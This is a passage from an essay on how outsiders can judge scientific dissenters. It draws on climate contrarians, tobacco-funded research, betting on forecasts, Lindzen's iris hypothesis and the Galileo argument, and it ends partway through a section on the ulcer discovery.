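Publicity is a poor guide to a scientist's publication record. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate researchers. They took the contrarians' names from three sources: speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science; lead authors listed in a report published with Heartland's help; and profiles on DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate disinformation. They then searched about 200,000 research papers and 100,000 media articles for all 772 names.

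The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the scientists' 17,530. In 30 mainstream outlets the numbers were almost equal, at 2,482 and 2,463. But 162 of the contrarians had no papers in the research database. When Petersen and colleagues compared the other 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists, the scientists appeared in 38% more articles in the mainstream outlets. The contrarians' overall lead came largely from people who were not scientists, on blogs and smaller news sites.

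The climate scientist Judith Curry, one of the contrarians named, objected in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'* (2019) that the group mixed scientists with politicians and journalists, and that the study had relied on a partisan website to decide who belonged in it. She pointed out that the group included Scott Denning, who accepts the consensus and had gone to a Heartland conference to defend it. In an *Addendum* (2020), Petersen and colleagues acknowledged that eight of the contrarians had also qualified for the list of most-cited scientists. Some qualified only because they had been confused with researchers of the same name, but a few had made considerable contributions to the field. The National Association of Scholars, a campaigning group unconnected with the National Academy, called the published names a "blacklist". Its president, Peter Wood, reported in *Letters to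 the Big Three* (2019) that they had since been taken down.

Petersen and colleagues chose one group for its public dissent and the other for its citations, so the first predictably got more publicity per paper and the second far more citations. They also counted every mention of a name, including dismissive ones. The study therefore cannot establish how much journalists favour contrarians. It still gives observers good reason to look up a commentator's papers, and Denning's case is a reason to check the individual instead of trusting a list.

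### Trying to reproduce 38 papers

Counting papers does not measure their quality. Rasmus Benestad, a Norwegian climate scientist, and six co-authors therefore tried to reproduce 38 contrarian papers in *Learning from mistakes in climate research* (online 2015, print 2016), and published their computer code. According to the abstract, as reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair, the most common fault was leaving out relevant work or data that did not fit the conclusion. Other faults were inadequate testing of models, unsuitable statistics, false dichotomies and mistaken or incomplete physics.

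A 2011 paper by Ole Humlum and colleagues had several of these faults. It matched cycles of the sun and moon to 4,000 years of temperatures and offered the result as a way to forecast the climate. Nuccitelli, one of Benestad's co-authors, explains in *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers* that Humlum's team had discarded about 6,000 years of earlier data. The model failed when Benestad's team ran it on those years.

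A more technical dispute concerned a 2004 paper by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, which reported that local warming trends were related to economic activity. This would cast doubt on the temperature record. They tested their statistical model 500 times, each time hiding a random 30% of the weather stations and predicting the hidden trends from the rest. But neighbouring stations warm at similar rates, and stations in the same country share economic figures, so a hidden station was likely to closely resemble a visible one, which made the test too easy. Benestad fitted the model to stations south of about 35°N and tried to predict the trends further north, but the economic figures could not explain them.

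McKitrick rejected the criticism and called this an extreme version of the test. According to Benestad's *Anti-scientists* (2016), McKitrick also asked for the pages about his work to be retracted. An observer without training in statistics could easily grasp the idea of a test with near-twins in it, but could not have settled the argument.

Benestad's team chose the most visible contrarian papers rather than a random sample, and did not run the same checks on a matching set of mainstream papers. Nuccitelli accepts that those checks would find some errors in mainstream papers too. The study is good evidence that a flawed paper can pass peer review, but it does not show how much more often contrarian papers are flawed. Nuccitelli also noticed that the papers attributed warming to different causes, such as the sun, the orbits of other planets and the oceans, and sometimes contradicted one another.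 An outsider can see this disagreement without doing any mathematics, but it is only weak evidence, since critics of a mistaken theory may also disagree about what should replace it.

### Soon and Baliunas

In January 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published a review by Willie Soon, whose later contracts with energy companies became notorious, and his fellow astrophysicist Sallie Baliunas. They examined more than 240 studies of tree rings, glaciers and other natural records of past climate, and concluded that the twentieth century was probably not the warmest of the past thousand years. The review met the narrowest standard for genuine dissent, since it was a peer-reviewed paper on the disputed claim itself.

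Specialists quickly objected, partly because Soon and Baliunas had counted unusually wet or dry periods, as well as warm ones, as signs of an earlier warm age. Michael Mann and eleven colleagues published a rebuttal in July. By then the White House had tried to get the paper into a government report on the environment, and Senator James Inhofe had called a hearing about it.

*Climate Research* had no chief editor at the time, and authors could send a paper to any of its ten editors. Clare Goodess, one of the ten, describes what happened in *Stormy Times for Climate Research* (2003). Chris de Freitas, who had published sceptical views on climate, handled the paper and sent it to four reviewers, none of whom recommended rejection. The publisher, Otto Kinne, decided the review had been done properly, but appointed another editor, Hans von Storch, to take charge from August. Von Storch drafted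 an editorial about the affair and resigned when Kinne refused to let him print it without every editor's agreement. Goodess then resigned too. Three more editors had left by November, and RealClimate later put the total at six.

In August Kinne wrote that the paper's conclusions might be true but did not follow convincingly from its evidence, and that the journal should have asked for revisions. An observer who relied on peer review in February 2003 would have been misled, but by August the rebuttal, the resignations and Kinne's statement were public. A single new paper is weak evidence even when it addresses exactly the right question, and an observer would have lost very little by waiting six months for specialists to respond.

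### Does the majority control the journals?

Contrarians often reply that this marker is circular. The majority edits the journals and reviews the papers, so it can keep dissenters out and then cite their short publication records as proof that they are not experts. If so, a short record would be evidence of unpopular views rather than incompetence.

Some climate scientists did want to keep certain work out. In a March 2003 email about the Soon and Baliunas paper, Phil Jones of the University of East Anglia said he had complained to von Storch about de Freitas "but got nowhere". In another of the university's stolen emails, according to Scientific American, the writer spoke of redefining peer-reviewed literature to exclude some papers from the IPCC's 2007 report. The papers appeared in the report anyway.

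Dissenters have published a great deal. Anderegg's team found 93 unconvinced researchers with at least 20 climate publications each, and all 38 papers that Benestad tried to reproduce had been published. In *Pal review*, written for DeSmog, John Mashey alleged that de Freitas helped a circle of allies publish their work. SourceWatch's *Climate Research (journal)* cites Mashey's count of 14 papers by sceptics that de Freitas accepted between 1997 and 2003. In 2011 Roy Spencer and William Braswell published a paper in *Remote Sensing* that challenged mainstream estimates of warming, and the editor resigned over its failed review. Outside climate science, Duesberg also published his theory of AIDS.

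Gatekeeping can also work against critics of dissenting papers. Benestad recounts in his post *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015) that five journals turned down his study before a sixth accepted it. The hostile reviewers included the economists McKitrick, whose own paper was among the 38 the study examined, and Richard Tol. In the comments, McKitrick replied that editors had consulted him because the study criticised him, and that he never had a veto. Tol said that 38 papers were too many to replicate and too few to reveal a pattern.

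The claim that journals shut dissenters out is false for climate. A milder version, that dissenters have to meet a higher standard, is much harder to test. Stephen Schneider, one of Anderegg's co-authors, complained that the people making the charge had no figures on how often journals rejected their papers, but without those figures nobody can rule the charge out either. In *the top five climate science scandals*, Roger Pielke cites a 2022 review of extreme weather trends by Italian scientists, which the journal later retracted. Pielke thinks the journal retracted it because its conclusions were politically unhelpful, whereas the editors said they had lost confidence in those conclusions.

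Doctorates offer some evidence of expertise that does not depend on climate journals. In a sample of the unconvinced researchers, 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of a sample of mainstream climate scientists. Unconvinced researchers with at least 20 publications had received their doctorates about ten years earlier on average than their mainstream counterparts, so they had more time to publish.

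Aarstad, a critic of Anderegg's study, raised the deeper objection that the dominant view may not turn out to be true. Anderegg and his colleagues replied in a letter (opening reposted by Climate Change Psychology, 2010) that people managing a risk need a way to judge scientific confidence and cannot wait to see who was right. That is a good answer for a legislator who has to vote this year, but it doesn't show that the majority is right.

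### Hans Eysenck

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at what is now part of King's College London, had a strong publication record by almost any measure, and when he died in 1997 he was among the most cited psychologists in the world. He argued that personality did much more than smoking to determine who died of cancer, and he received more than £800,000 from the tobacco industry.

Much of his evidence came from studies with Ronald Grossarth-Maticek, who had followed large groups of people in Yugoslavia and Germany. In one, 600 people with supposedly disease-prone personalities received and discussed a leaflet on taking control of their lives. After thirteen years, 32% of them had died, compared with 82% of a similar group who got no leaflet, a far larger effect than any known drug produces.

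Eysenck was eminent and had published peer-reviewed papers on the disputed claim itself, some of them in *Personality and Individual Differences*, a journal he had founded and edited. But his reputation came from research on personality, and he had no comparable standing in cancer research. An observer who insisted on expertise in that field would have been more cautious than one who looked at his total citations.

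Other specialists published serious doubts in 1991 and 1992, including a critique in the *British Medical Journal* by Anthony Pelosi and Louis Appleby. King's College did not investigate until 2019, when it judged 26 of the joint papers "unsafe", and journals then retracted more than a dozen. Readers could have found the published criticism more than 25 years before that official verdict, and British newspapers had reported Eysenck's tobacco money in 1996.

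### The Energy Department's climate report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, who had run a fracking company, chose five well-known sceptics to write a report on greenhouse gases. As a group, they were far better qualified than Seitz had been. John Christy and Roy Spencer had built one of the main satellite records of global temperature, and Curry had chaired a university department of earth and atmospheric sciences. McKitrick, an economist, had published on the temperature record. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former chief scientist of the oil company BP, was eminent but had published little on climate.

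The authors had about two months to write the report. Wright said he had no control over their conclusions. Department staff reviewed a draft anonymously, but it did not go through journal review. The report, published on 29 July, argued that warming from carbon dioxide would do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive cuts in emissions might do more harm than good. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited the report in a proposal to revoke its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for regulating them.

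Five weeks later more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a rebuttal of over 400 pages. They accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting other people's research. Zeke Hausfather, for example, said the report had used a chart from the supplement to his 2019 study to cast doubt on climate models, but had ignored the study's main finding that earlier models had predicted warming well. An observer could check that complaint by reading the summary of his paper.

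The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had meanwhile begun their own review of the evidence behind the 2009 finding. In September their committee concluded that the finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and was now supported by even stronger evidence. The committee was responding to the agency's proposal rather than assessing the five authors' work, but its conclusion contradicted the government's use of that work.

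The campaigning organisations Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists had sued in August under a law that requires federal advisory groups to be balanced and to meet in public. Wright dissolved the group in September. On 30 January 2026, William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had broken that law. The ruling concerned how the government had set up and run the group, not whether its science was right. When the environmental agency revoked the 2009 finding in February, it said it was not relying on the report.

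The authors' earlier papers had gone through journals but this report had not, so their publication records were not evidence that it was reliable. An observer could have seen this difference on the day the report came out, though one who looked only at credentials would reasonably have taken it seriously.

### Whose credentials people accept

All of this assumes that observers read a scientist's record fairly. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), the experiment Anderson cites, suggests that they often do not. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman gave every invented author a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They presented these authors to a sample of about 1,500 American adults and varied at random whether an author described a risk as high or low in a book.

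People were much more likely to accept the climate author as an expert when the author's conclusion fit their values, even though the author's career stayed the same. The researchers found the same kind of bias when the topic was nuclear waste storage or letting people carry concealed handguns.

Someone with good independent evidence that the planet is warming has some reason to think less of a scientist who denies it. But an observer who rates experts by whether they accept a conclusion cannot then treat their opinions as evidence for it. Kahan's participants saw only general credentials, much like those Seitz listed in 1996, and might have found a long list of papers on the disputed claim harder to dismiss. It is safest to look up a scientist's papers before finding out which side the scientist is on.

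## Testable predictions and bets as a marker

A dated prediction can save observers from having to decide whose credentials to trust, because anyone can look up the temperature or count the deaths when the date arrives. Goldman thought a track record of such predictions might be a novice's best evidence. But a prediction is informative even before anyone knows the result, because it names a finding that would count against whoever made it. A sponsor who never names such a finding can respond to every unwelcome study by asking for another. The Frank Statement, for example, promised research but named no finding that would persuade the cigarette companies that smoking caused cancer.

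Honest scientists also ask for more research, but they can usually say what findings would change their minds. A dissenter who names those findings in advance risks having to back down in public. Someone hired to keep a controversy alive has good reason to avoid that risk. Willingness to commit is therefore some evidence that a dissenter is sincere, though whether they are right depends on the result.

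### What makes a prediction usable

A usable prediction has a date and a measurement that both sides accept, and the two sides give it different odds. "The planet will eventually cool" has no date, and "warming will turn out to be a minor problem" doesn't specify what to measure. "London will be warmer next July than next January" has both, but climate experts all agree about it, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

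The further apart two sides' predictions are, the more the result should change an observer's view of which side is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mainstream scientist gives a 90% chance that the next decade will be warmer than this one, and a contrarian gives 30%. If it is warmer, the observer's odds in favour of the mainstream view should rise by a factor of 90 ÷ 30 = 3. If it is not, they should fall by a factor of 70 ÷ 10 = 7. The fall is larger because the mainstream scientist made the more confident prediction.

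### Fisher's genes and the Nordic twins

Researchers could use twins to test Fisher's idea that the same genes lead people to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In his own data, identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins, which was evidence that genes affect smoking, but not that they explain the cancer.

To test whether genes explained the whole link between smoking and lung cancer, researchers needed identical twins of whom only one smoked. If genes explained it, the twins would get lung cancer equally often, because they have the same genes. If smoking caused the disease, the smokers would get it more often.

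The first results seemed to favor Fisher. *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease* (Kaprio and Koskenvuo, 1990) describes a Danish report on 1,584 such pairs, identical and fraternal, that found no overall difference in deaths. Early Swedish reports found little or no difference among identical male twins. But the studies had few identical pairs and followed them only briefly, and the Swedish smokers in those male pairs averaged only about seven cigarettes a day.

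Kaprio and Koskenvuo used a 1975 survey to identify 2,488 pairs of Finnish twins in which only one twin had smoked regularly. They followed deaths until 1987 and combined the lung cancer figures with 21 years of Swedish data. Among identical twins, six smokers and no non-smokers had died of lung cancer. Among fraternal twins, 21 smokers and two non-smokers had.

On Fisher's hypothesis, each of the six deaths was as likely to be the non-smoker's as the smoker's, so the chance that all six would be the smoker's was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. If smoking multiplies the risk by nine, as the early studies suggested, the chance was about (9/10)⁶, or 53%. Even with only six deaths, the result therefore favours smoking over genes as the cause by about 34 to 1.

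A much larger study, *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking* (Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, 2016), followed about 115,000 Nordic twins for a median of 28.5 years. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, that twin had 5.4 times the other's risk of lung cancer, with a plausible range of 2.1 to 14. In fraternal pairs the figure was 5.0. If shared genes had produced the link, it should have disappeared in identical twins. Genes still accounted for an estimated 41% of the variation in susceptibility among twins who both smoked. The same method has since linked smoking to several other cancers, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Cancer in twin pairs* (2022).

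Fisher died before he could respond, but Eysenck was still blaming personality rather than smoking in 1988. Kaprio and Koskenvuo also checked this and found that the smoking and non-smoking twins scored alike on extraversion, neuroticism and stress. The smokers drank slightly more and exercised less, but neither habit could explain the lung cancer.

In 1958, an observer could credit Fisher with proposing a testable genetic explanation, but the twin evidence that answered it took another thirty years to arrive. That was far too long to wait before acting on cigarettes, especially since Cornfield had given strong reasons to reject the explanation in 1959.

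### Lindzen's iris

Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of the few prominent climate contrarians to have proposed a physical mechanism that would make warming harmless. Lindzen, Chou and Hou (2001), in *Does the Earth Have an Adaptive Infrared Iris?*, suggested that the tropics have a natural thermostat:

1. As the sea warms, tropical storm clouds turn more of their water into rain.
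2. Less ice is left to spread out as cirrus, a high cloud that traps heat.
3. With less cirrus, more heat escapes to space, as though the iris of an eye had opened.

In twenty months of Japanese satellite images of the western Pacific, the area of cirrus, relative to that of the storm clouds producing it, shrank by about 22% for each degree that the sea beneath the clouds warmed. Lindzen and colleagues then estimated what this would do to the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, using a standard formula:

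warming = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

Here 1.2°C is the warming if nothing else changed, and f is the sum of the feedbacks, which are positive if they amplify warming and negative if they dampen it. In the climate models of the time, f ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, which gives 1.5°C to 4°C. The iris contributed between −0.45 and −1.1. At its strongest, it would lower f from 0.7 to −0.4, and warming from 4°C to about 0.9°C. SpaceNews carried a press release saying that the effect could cut projected warming by two thirds.

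The paper itself was more careful, calling its results "tentative at best" and proposing building the effect into a full climate model to see what happened. American government agencies had funded the research. An observer in 2001 therefore had three signs of genuine dissent: a specialist author, public funding and a proposed test.

Other specialists soon found problems with the evidence. Dessler (2015), in *The return of the iris effect?*, recounts that Lindzen's replies convinced few of them. In 2015 Thorsten Mauritsen and Bjorn Stevens ran the test by making the clouds in a climate model rain more readily as the planet warmed. Even with the strongest version of the effect, doubling carbon dioxide still warmed the model by 2.2°C, down from 2.8°C. Cirrus reflects sunlight as well as trapping heat, so when it shrinks, more heat gets out but more sunlight gets in. In a comment under Dessler's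 article, Mauritsen added that the same change made a second model warm more.

Later work has supported the idea that these clouds shrink as the climate warms, but not that the shrinking causes strong cooling. McKim, Bony and Dufresne (2024), in *Weak anvil cloud area feedback suggested by physical and observational constraints*, estimate that the clouds shrink by about 4% per degree of warming, and that this barely changes the warming overall. The area would have to change by around 50% per degree to produce the strongest cooling that a recent scientific assessment had not ruled out. Sokol, Wall and Hartmann, in *Greater climate sensitivity implied by anvil cloud thinning*, found that in eleven detailed models the thick, reflective clouds shrank most, which slightly increased warming.

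Lindzen's response was mixed. He complained publicly, in an article reproduced by RealClimate, that journals shifted their standards for papers that questioned accepted views. In 2009 he and Yong-Sang Choi published new satellite evidence. Lynch, in *Revisiting the Iris Effect*, reports a NASA scientist's objections that the pair had treated the tropics as a closed system and then applied the result to the whole globe. Lindzen later admitted to the *New York Times*, in an interview quoted by Mother Jones (2012), that the paper contained "some stupid mistakes". Lindzen and Choi (2021), in *The Iris Effect*, say that the shrinkage of cirrus is now very clear. They argue that climate models make cirrus block too much sunlight, which would hide the cooling effect of the shrinkage.

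Joel Norris, a cloud scientist, told InsideClimate News for *Why the Discredited Cloud Theory of Global Warming Won't Die* that when a test goes against Lindzen's view, Lindzen "just looks for something else to support it". Berkson did the same over smoking, changing his argument but keeping his conclusion. But Lindzen admitted errors, and his later argument concerns a real uncertainty. He looks much more like a stubborn scientist than someone spreading doubts he does not hold.

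Some of his critics were impatient too. In 2006 a reviewer asked Dessler why anyone was still working on the iris, and Dessler withdrew the paper. Mauritsen, who thinks the effect might help explain observed changes in rainfall, urged colleagues to investigate every possibility. Istvan (2015), writing on Judith Curry's blog, took the 2015 modelling as new evidence that climate science was not settled, although the modellers had added the effect by hand and still got substantial warming.

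### The satellite record and its error

Since late 1978, satellites have measured microwaves from the atmosphere, which researchers convert into temperatures. For years, the record that John Christy and Roy Spencer built from these measurements showed much less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface. Climate models predicted that the lower atmosphere would warm slightly faster than the surface, so either the models or one of the records had to be wrong. Contrarians used the mismatch as evidence against the models.

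The satellites' orbits drift, so each satellite gradually passes over a given place at a different time of day. Unless researchers correct for this, the normal difference between midday and evening temperatures can look like a change in climate. In August 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz reported in *Science* that Christy and Spencer had applied this correction wrongly, and that the error mostly affected the tropics. Gavin (2005) reports in *Et Tu LT?* that fixing it raised their warming trend from 0.086°C to 0.12°C per decade. Mears and Wentz's own record showed 0.19°C.

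Christy and Spencer handled the correction well. On 7 August, before the *Science* paper appeared, they posted a notice that credited Mears and Wentz with finding the error and announced a corrected record (quoted in Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements*, 2005). They also admitted the error in a letter to *Science* that November (RealClimate, *More satellite stuff*, 2005). They remained sceptical about dangerous warming, which was consistent with accepting the correction, since their corrected record still showed less warming than their rivals' did.

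People who had relied on the record faced a simpler test, which was whether they would change their view once it was corrected. Gavin quotes one contrarian who would not put much faith in climate models "as long as weather satellites show that the atmosphere is not warming". The corrected record made it much harder to claim that this condition still held. A journalist could have asked the contrarian that week whether they now trusted the models more.

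The episode also shows that two measurements can agree without independently confirming each other. Christy and Spencer had defended their record by pointing out that weather balloons gave similar trends. Another paper published that August found that errors in the balloons' daytime readings had also hidden some warming.

### Annan's $10,000 bet

James Annan, a British climate modeller, spent years inviting contrarians to bet on their forecasts. He told E&E News that he wanted to find out "whether they really believe what they say". In 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, accepted a $10,000 bet. They expected the sun to become less active and the planet to cool. According to DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017), Annan would win if the average global temperature was higher in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003, based on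 figures from an American government data centre.

These terms made the prediction testable. By the end of 2017 Annan had clearly won, but the Russians did not pay. E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* reports Annan's account that Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for $100,000 instead. RealClimate (2021) adds that the pair had not answered emails in two years, and cites the bet as an example of one made in bad faith.

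The Russians may have been sincere in 2005 and unwilling to lose the money in 2017. But someone who never intends to pay risks nothing by accepting a bet, so accepting is good evidence of belief only if a third party holds the money or the bettor would be ashamed to default. Physicists who lost a bet on whether experiments would find a family of hypothetical particles paid in 2016, with bottles of good cognac, according to doc.surf's *Scientific wager*.

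At a 2011 conference where most participants doubted that humans were warming the planet, Chris Hope, a climate economist at Cambridge, offered to bet £1,000 that 2015 would be hotter than 2008. Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge accepted. dana1981 (2016), in *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming*, quotes Hope as saying that the bets made him £1,334, after he had shared some of the risk with Annan.

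Bets can also expose exaggerated warnings. RealClimate recounts that the climate modeller William Connolley often won money from people who expected Arctic sea ice to collapse within a few years. Connolley expected the ice to keep shrinking along its existing trend.

### What refusing a bet reveals

Annan had approached Lindzen before he found the Russians. In November 2004 the magazine *Reason* reported that Lindzen would take bets that the world would be cooler in twenty years. Annan and Lindzen could not agree on terms. Annan said Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1. Lindzen said the magazine had misquoted him, and that he had asked for 2 to 1 in a bet against a rise of more than 0.4°C.

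The odds matter because they put a limit on what a person who cares only about the money can believe. Someone who stakes $1 to win $W gains on average if the chance of winning is above this figure:

break-even chance = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

| Winnings offered for each $1 staked on cooling | A person who refuses thinks the chance of cooling is below |
|---|---|
| $1 | 50% |
| $2 | 33% |
| $10 | 9% |
| $50 | 2% |

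If Annan is right that Lindzen would accept nothing less than 50 to 1, Lindzen privately thought cooling had only about a 2% chance and did not disagree much with mainstream scientists. On Lindzen's account, he gave at least a one-in-three chance that warming would stay below 0.4°C. That is a real disagreement, and it fits his belief in a natural thermostat. The year 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer than 2004, so he would have lost either bet.

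But people haggle, so somebody who asks for 50 to 1 might settle for 10 to 1. An observer learns more from a series of firm answers to bets at different odds. Someone who accepts at 50 to 1 and refuses at 20 to 1 must put their chance of winning between 2% and 5%.

People may also refuse a bet for many reasons unrelated to the science. They may dislike gambling, be unable to spare the money, or not want it tied up for two decades. They may also reasonably doubt that they'd be paid. Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (2024) says that a surprising number of people back out. The columnist James Delingpole declined Hope's £1,000 bet but later gave $75 to a proposed fund that would invest against global warming. The small donation could mean that he was not very confident, or just that £1,000 was a lot of money to him.

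For a well-funded campaign, a $10,000 bet is a cheap way to look confident, so accepting one is only weak evidence of sincerity in anyone with a rich sponsor. Refusing a bet is also weak evidence of bad faith.

Winning one bet can also be luck. Someone who thinks temperatures wander with no trend would have given Annan about an even chance. Even if he was certain to win on the mainstream view, his win only doubles the odds of that view relative to the no-trend view. It counts more heavily against the Russians' theory, under which warming was unlikely. Several bets over separate periods would be stronger evidence, but they take decades to settle.

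### Dissenters who are only uncertain

Some honest dissenters have no rival forecast. A scientist may think climate models handle clouds so badly that nobody can say whether doubling carbon dioxide will cause 1°C of warming or 6°C. Demanding a single number from that scientist would be unfair and would reward overconfident people on both sides.

An observer can check whether people accept the consequences of the uncertainty they profess. Anyone who thinks that 1°C and 6°C of warming are both plausible should worry about 6°C, and should not argue as if only the low figure were possible. A person who thinks a question is evenly balanced should be willing, in principle, to bet on either answer if offered odds of 3 to 1. A sincere doubter can also usually describe an observation that would narrow the range, even if nobody can make it yet. Someone who calls a danger unproven for twenty years without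 ever describing such an observation is behaving more like the cigarette companies than like Fisher.

### A blind test of contrarian claims

Many contrarian claims concern data that already exist, so researchers can test them without waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. But it is hard to find judges whose opinions about climate change do not affect their verdicts. In *A blind expert test of contrarian claims about climate data* (2016), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and three colleagues solved this problem by not telling the judges that the data were about climate.

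Lewandowsky explains the method in *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate* (Shaping Tomorrow's World). The team took common contrarian statements, such as "Arctic ice is recovering", and the data they referred to. The researchers relabelled the data as fictitious economic or population figures and reworded the statements to match, so a claim about ice might become a claim about a shrinking town. They then asked economists and statisticians whether each statement was accurate. The experts judged the contrarian claims misleading and the mainstream readings of the same data accurate.

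Kahan's volunteers rated scientists partly by whether they shared the scientists' views. These judges could not, because they did not know the question was about climate. They also did not need specialist knowledge of the atmosphere. Anyone who can read a graph can see whether one good year has reversed a thirty-year decline, so a newspaper could run a rough version of the test in an afternoon.

The choice of claims is easier to attack. The blog HotWhopper (2016) reports Jonathan Jones's objection that the study depended on which data the team chose. Lewandowsky replied that a Google search and a separate experiment with climate experts had shown the six scenarios to be representative. That answers the charge that the team picked only easy targets, but the test still covers just six scenarios. Economists looking at relabelled figures also could not have judged arguments that depend on physics,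 such as Lindzen's about whether cirrus cools the planet.

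## Later vindication as a marker

A dissenter is vindicated when later evidence persuades the expert community that they were right. Vindication is the strongest evidence of who was right, but it usually comes after legislators have voted or patients have taken a drug. It also doesn't prove that the dissenter was independent. Fisher would still have been a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers if the twin studies had supported his theory about genes.

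### The Galileo argument

Dissenters who are still waiting for vindication often point to someone who has already had it. In a televised debate in September 2011, Rick Perry, the governor of Texas and a presidential candidate, defended his doubts about climate science by saying that Galileo "got outvoted for a spell". The argument has three steps:

1. Experts rejected the great discoverers of the past.
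2. Experts reject this person.
3. So this person may be a great discoverer.

The first premise is true of some discoverers and false of others. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors were using them within weeks. Even Galileo fits the premise poorly. In 1611, Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed much of what he had seen through his telescope, and the court that condemned him in 1633 was a religious one.

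"Reject" can also mean different things. The Inquisition forced Galileo to recant, whereas journals published Lindzen's iris hypothesis and other specialists spent years testing it.

The conclusion is only that the person "may" be a great discoverer, which is true of almost anyone. An observer needs to know how likely it is, which depends on how many rejected dissenters were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people dissent from well-established claims and 10 of them are right. Experts at first reject 90% of those who are right and 99% of those who are wrong.

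| | Experts reject them at first | Experts accept them at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong | 980 | 10 | 990 |

Of the 989 rejected dissenters, 9 are right, or about 0.9%, compared with 1% of all dissenters. Rejection is therefore weak evidence against a dissenter, even when experts reject nine in ten of those who are right. It would be evidence in a dissenter's favour only if experts rejected a larger share of right dissenters than of wrong ones. The argument sounds convincing because people remember only the nine who are right.

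The chance that a rejected dissenter is right depends much more on how many dissenters were right to begin with than on the rejection itself. Suppose that in a young field 200 of 1,000 dissenters are right, and experts reject 180 of them along with 792 of the 800 who are wrong. A rejected dissenter would then have about a 19% chance of being right, which is too high to ignore.

### How often dissenters turn out to be right

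Nobody has reliably counted dissenters and how often they turn out to be right, partly because failed theories leave few traces. There is a partial count for people who say that a danger is imaginary. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts on regulation. They found 88 cases, of which only four met their definition of a real false alarm. If those cases were typical, somebody who called a regulated danger a false alarm would be right about once in 22 times.

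That figure is probably too low. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study counted many highly uncertain risks as real, even where nobody had shown any harm. Some of those risks may yet prove harmless. The 88 cases were also ones that somebody had chosen to complain about, so they weren't a random sample of warnings.

In *What is future-proof science?*, the opening chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) argues that outsiders can recognise claims, across science in general, that scientists will never abandon. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. If he is right, no one who dissented from such a claim has yet been vindicated.

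Critics doubt that an outsider can apply the test. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, asks how much diversity is enough, and whether scientists could have established any facts before universities admitted women. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, replies that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim can be a fact without meeting them. He uses the diversity condition to exclude nineteenth-century physics, because almost all its practitioners were wealthy white men from a few Western countries. Later physicists overturned that field's confident claims, so excluding them makes counterexamples to his record harder to find, but the record then covers fewer claims.

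De Melo-Martín suspects that the reasoning is circular, because we recognise a diverse enough community by the lasting facts it produces. Vickers answers that we can check some facts independently. For example, satellites now measure continental drift, so the community that agreed on drift can serve as a benchmark.

Measuring agreement is also difficult. Vickers suggests looking for debate in the main conferences and journals, since a question that still divides experts will come up there. Mößner objects that outsiders do not know which conferences matter, and that peer review and citation counts are poor guides to quality. Vickers replies that when he asked the chatbot GPT-4 for the main conferences on dinosaur extinction, its list matched the ones he had consulted. He also wants an institute to survey scientists regularly.

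A perfect record is less impressive if it is short. If *n* independent cases include no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Vickers lists 30 examples of settled facts in his first chapter. Even if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be up to 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a failure. Science has produced many more settled claims than that, but nobody surveyed scientists about most of them, and large, diverse scientific communities are fairly recent.

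Vickers's test is useful today for a claim like "smoking causes cancer", but it would not have helped anyone in 1954, when scientists had not yet reached a consensus.

### Ulcers, quasicrystals and fetal X-rays

Miller names Marshall and Warren among the dissenters whose views became the consensus. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples, and Marshall, a doctor, helped him study 100 patients. They reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers (ulcers just below the stomach) had the bacteria.

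That year Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. This was excellent evidence of his sincerity but weaker evidence for his theory. Other laboratories were already finding the same bacteria, and their results were more informative. In a 1988 trial by Marshall's group, ulcers came back within a year in 21% of patients who had cleared the infection and 84% of those who had not. An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, ten years after the *Lancet* paper. Companies selling acid-reducing drugs, which many patients took for years, had no reason to promote the theory.

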